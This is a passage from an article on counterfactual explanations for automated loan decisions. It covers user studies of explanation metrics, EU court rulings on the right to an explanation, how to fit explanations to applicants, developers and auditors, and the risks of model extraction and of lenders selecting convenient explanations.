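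In a study that Warren and colleagues review, participants seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features. Both results raise doubts about methods that treat sparsity, or changing as few features as possible, as a goal in itself. Sparsity may still help people remember and use an explanation, but neither result measures that.

Trust in this sense is a belief about validity. One query to the model can show whether the belief is true, but applicants usually can't make that query. A bank could therefore satisfy applicants with feasible advice that they believe, even if some of it is wrong.

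*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which common metrics did not match people's preferences. The researchers then interviewed 43 people in two sessions each. One of their hypotheses was that people prefer the smallest change when each feature is weighted by how hard they find it to alter. They had participants choose between pairs of counterfactuals to learn each person's weights.

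In the loan example, this would mean asking the applicant at (3, 5) to choose between (7, 5) and (3, 1). Both satisfy the bank's alternative rule that income exceed debt by at least 2. Someone who chooses (3, 1) finds it easier to cut debt by 4 than to raise income by 4. The bank could then search with a distance that gives debt less weight, instead of using the same weights for everyone.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports a larger comparison of metrics with ratings. Its 167 participants each rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals, so about 24 people rated each one. The questions included whether the explanation was satisfying and whether the model's predicted class was accurate. Such ratings can help researchers choose metrics that reflect what people like, but the alcohol study shows that people's preferences are a poor guide to how well they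 can predict a model's output.

User tests have been rare. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any user test and about 7% tested a specific property of the proposed method.

### Maps without readers

Neither these experiments nor Becker and colleagues' tests had people use a region map, so it is unknown whether a map improves understanding.

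The loan example gives some reason for optimism. A reader who expects approval in the approved and uncertain regions of the bank's 80-query map would identify every approved applicant, and 56% of the applicants they expected to be approved would be. The resulting F1 of 0.72 is higher than the simulated reader achieved with any single explanation. But that map has only two features, and a reader could easily get lost among the many cuts needed for 14 features.

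In a simple, direct test, researchers could give one group a map, another the nearest counterfactual and a third a rule, then ask everyone to predict the model's decisions for new applicants. These applicants should come from the whole input space, because a counterfactual might work well near the factual while a map might work well elsewhere. Repeating the test with two, four and eight features would show how quickly the map loses any advantage it has.

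### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has clarified these rules in two cases about credit scores.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules by pointing out that the lender made the final choice. The court also quoted the GDPR's preamble, which lists the rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision among the safeguards for automated processing.

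The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that runs such a check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how.

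The press release adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. Sending the customer an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not concise and intelligible. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer-law blog post, notes that a detailed description of every step is not enough either.

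By using the word "could", the Court presents changes to the data as one suitable way to explain a decision, and does not require a counterfactual in every case. It is also unclear whether one counterfactual would satisfy the main duty. Suppose the bank also uses the applicant's postcode, but the nearest counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The applicant then learns that income and debt mattered, but not that the bank used the postcode.

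A short list of variations would fit the Court's description better than a single point. Under its original rule, the bank could tell the applicant at (3, 5) that no income would have been enough with a debt of 5, that no reduction in debt would have been enough with an income of 3, and that an income of 5 with a debt of 3 would have been enough. These three statements show how income and debt combine in the decision.

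Surrogates such as LORE's tree and LIME's line may also fail to meet the requirement to describe what the company "actually applied". A company that relies on one should at least check each statement against the real model before sending it.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the CJEU, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A regulator may therefore see much more of a model than a customer does.

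Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but the article doesn't prescribe a type of explanation.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision, which lenders give in an adverse-action notice. A notice that lists "income too low" and "debt too high" resembles a feature attribution more than a counterfactual. For the applicant at (3, 5), both reasons are true, but the notice doesn't show whether changing one would be enough for approval or how large the change must be.

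### Matching the explanation to the user

Mothilal and colleagues point out that counterfactuals can serve model designers, decision-makers and auditors as well as the person affected. These groups need different counterfactuals, and they often need something other than a counterfactual.

| User | Main question | Suitable methods | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What can I change, or should I contest the decision? | Several actionable counterfactuals, with a rule that gives thresholds | That the model now in use approves each suggestion |
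| Developer | Does the model rely on something it should not? | LIME or SHAP on many inputs, and counterfactuals without restrictions | Whether the pattern holds beyond a few cases |
| Auditor with queries only | Does the model treat groups differently? | Paired queries, group rules, and a region map if there are few features | How much of the input space the queries covered |
| Auditor with access to a tree-based model | The same | Exact regions and nearest counterfactuals from CF-Maps | That the lender uses this model for its decisions |

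An applicant needs options that are possible in practice. On the census data, Mothilal and colleagues found that more than a third of DiCE's counterfactuals that changed education were infeasible. Most of these had a higher degree but no increase in age. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half of the counterfactuals had a lower one. Filtering out infeasible counterfactuals after the search is simple but may leave the applicant with few options, so it is better to build feasibility limits into the search, as GeCo does.

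If an applicant can't change a feature, an anchor may be more useful than a counterfactual, because it can show that changing the other features won't help. An applicant who suspects a mistake needs to see the values the bank used, because a counterfactual can be correct for the income on record even when that income is wrong.

Developers checking a model should remove the restrictions that make counterfactuals useful to applicants, such as allowing changes only to actionable features. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a model that predicts reoffending would have changed its prediction for an African-American woman if the data had listed her as Caucasian. That is a strong reason to examine how the model uses race, and a developer who had allowed changes only to actionable features might have missed it. Another counterfactual suggested that people could earn more by getting married,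 which probably reflects a correlation in the census data.

LIME and SHAP are useful at this stage because a developer can scan the weights for many inputs to find features that should be irrelevant, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. The developer can then use a counterfactual search to test whether changing a suspicious feature changes the classifier's decisions.

An auditor has to make claims about many people. They can start by changing only the protected attribute in real records and querying the model again, which is a better strategy than collecting single explanations. If the decision stays the same for all of 299 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can be 95% confident that the attribute directly changes the decision for fewer than about 1% of such applicants. The test takes 598 queries and needs no explanation from the bank. It doesn't detect indirect effects, such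 as when the model uses a postcode closely linked to ethnicity.

An auditor looking for discrimination could compare how much members of each group would have to change to gain approval, or derive group rules like those of Amoukou and Brunel. Differences in the required changes show where to investigate, but they don't prove discrimination. A region map is most useful if the model has only a few features, since the auditor can reuse it for every group and look for small regions with unexpected decisions. The auditor should also sample new points and report how often the map's labels match the model's decisions.

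### Leakage and selective explanations

Useful explanations also help people who want to copy or exploit a model. Suppose that, under the bank's original rule, an applicant at (6, 5) receives (6, 3) as the nearest counterfactual, and another at (3, 2) receives (5, 2). Anyone who sees both explanations has good evidence for both of the bank's thresholds. *Exploiting explanations for model extraction via knowledge distillation* (Ezzeddine, Giordano and Ayoub, 2026) shows that outsiders can use counterfactuals to copy a model with fewer queries, and that adding privacy protection makes copying harder but lowers the quality of the explanations.

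The owner also has considerable freedom to decide what to reveal. Mothilal and colleagues note that a method's settings affect which counterfactuals it produces, and they consider it a problem if different users receive explanations generated with different settings. The owner would still choose the settings even if they were the same for everyone.

Under the bank's alternative rule, the applicant at (3, 5) could qualify by raising income to 7 or by cutting debt to 1. A bank that earns interest on debt might prefer customers to keep it. The bank could give changes in income a low weight in the distance, so that higher income becomes the standard advice and debt is rarely mentioned, and every counterfactual would still be valid.

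The model's owner can also steer the result by restricting which features may change. If the bank marks gender as unchangeable, the search will never return a counterfactual that changes gender, even if that change alone would reverse the decision. This is sensible for advice to applicants but hides what an auditor wants to find. If the method samples at random, the owner can also run the search many times and publish the most convenient result.

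An applicant who receives one valid counterfactual can't detect any of this, and an auditor can do so only by running a separate search on the same version of the model, with a different distance measure and no features held fixed. Regulators could make this easier by requiring lenders to record the model version, distance measure, fixed features and random seed behind each explanation. The auditor could then reproduce the lender's explanation and see how it changes under other settings.
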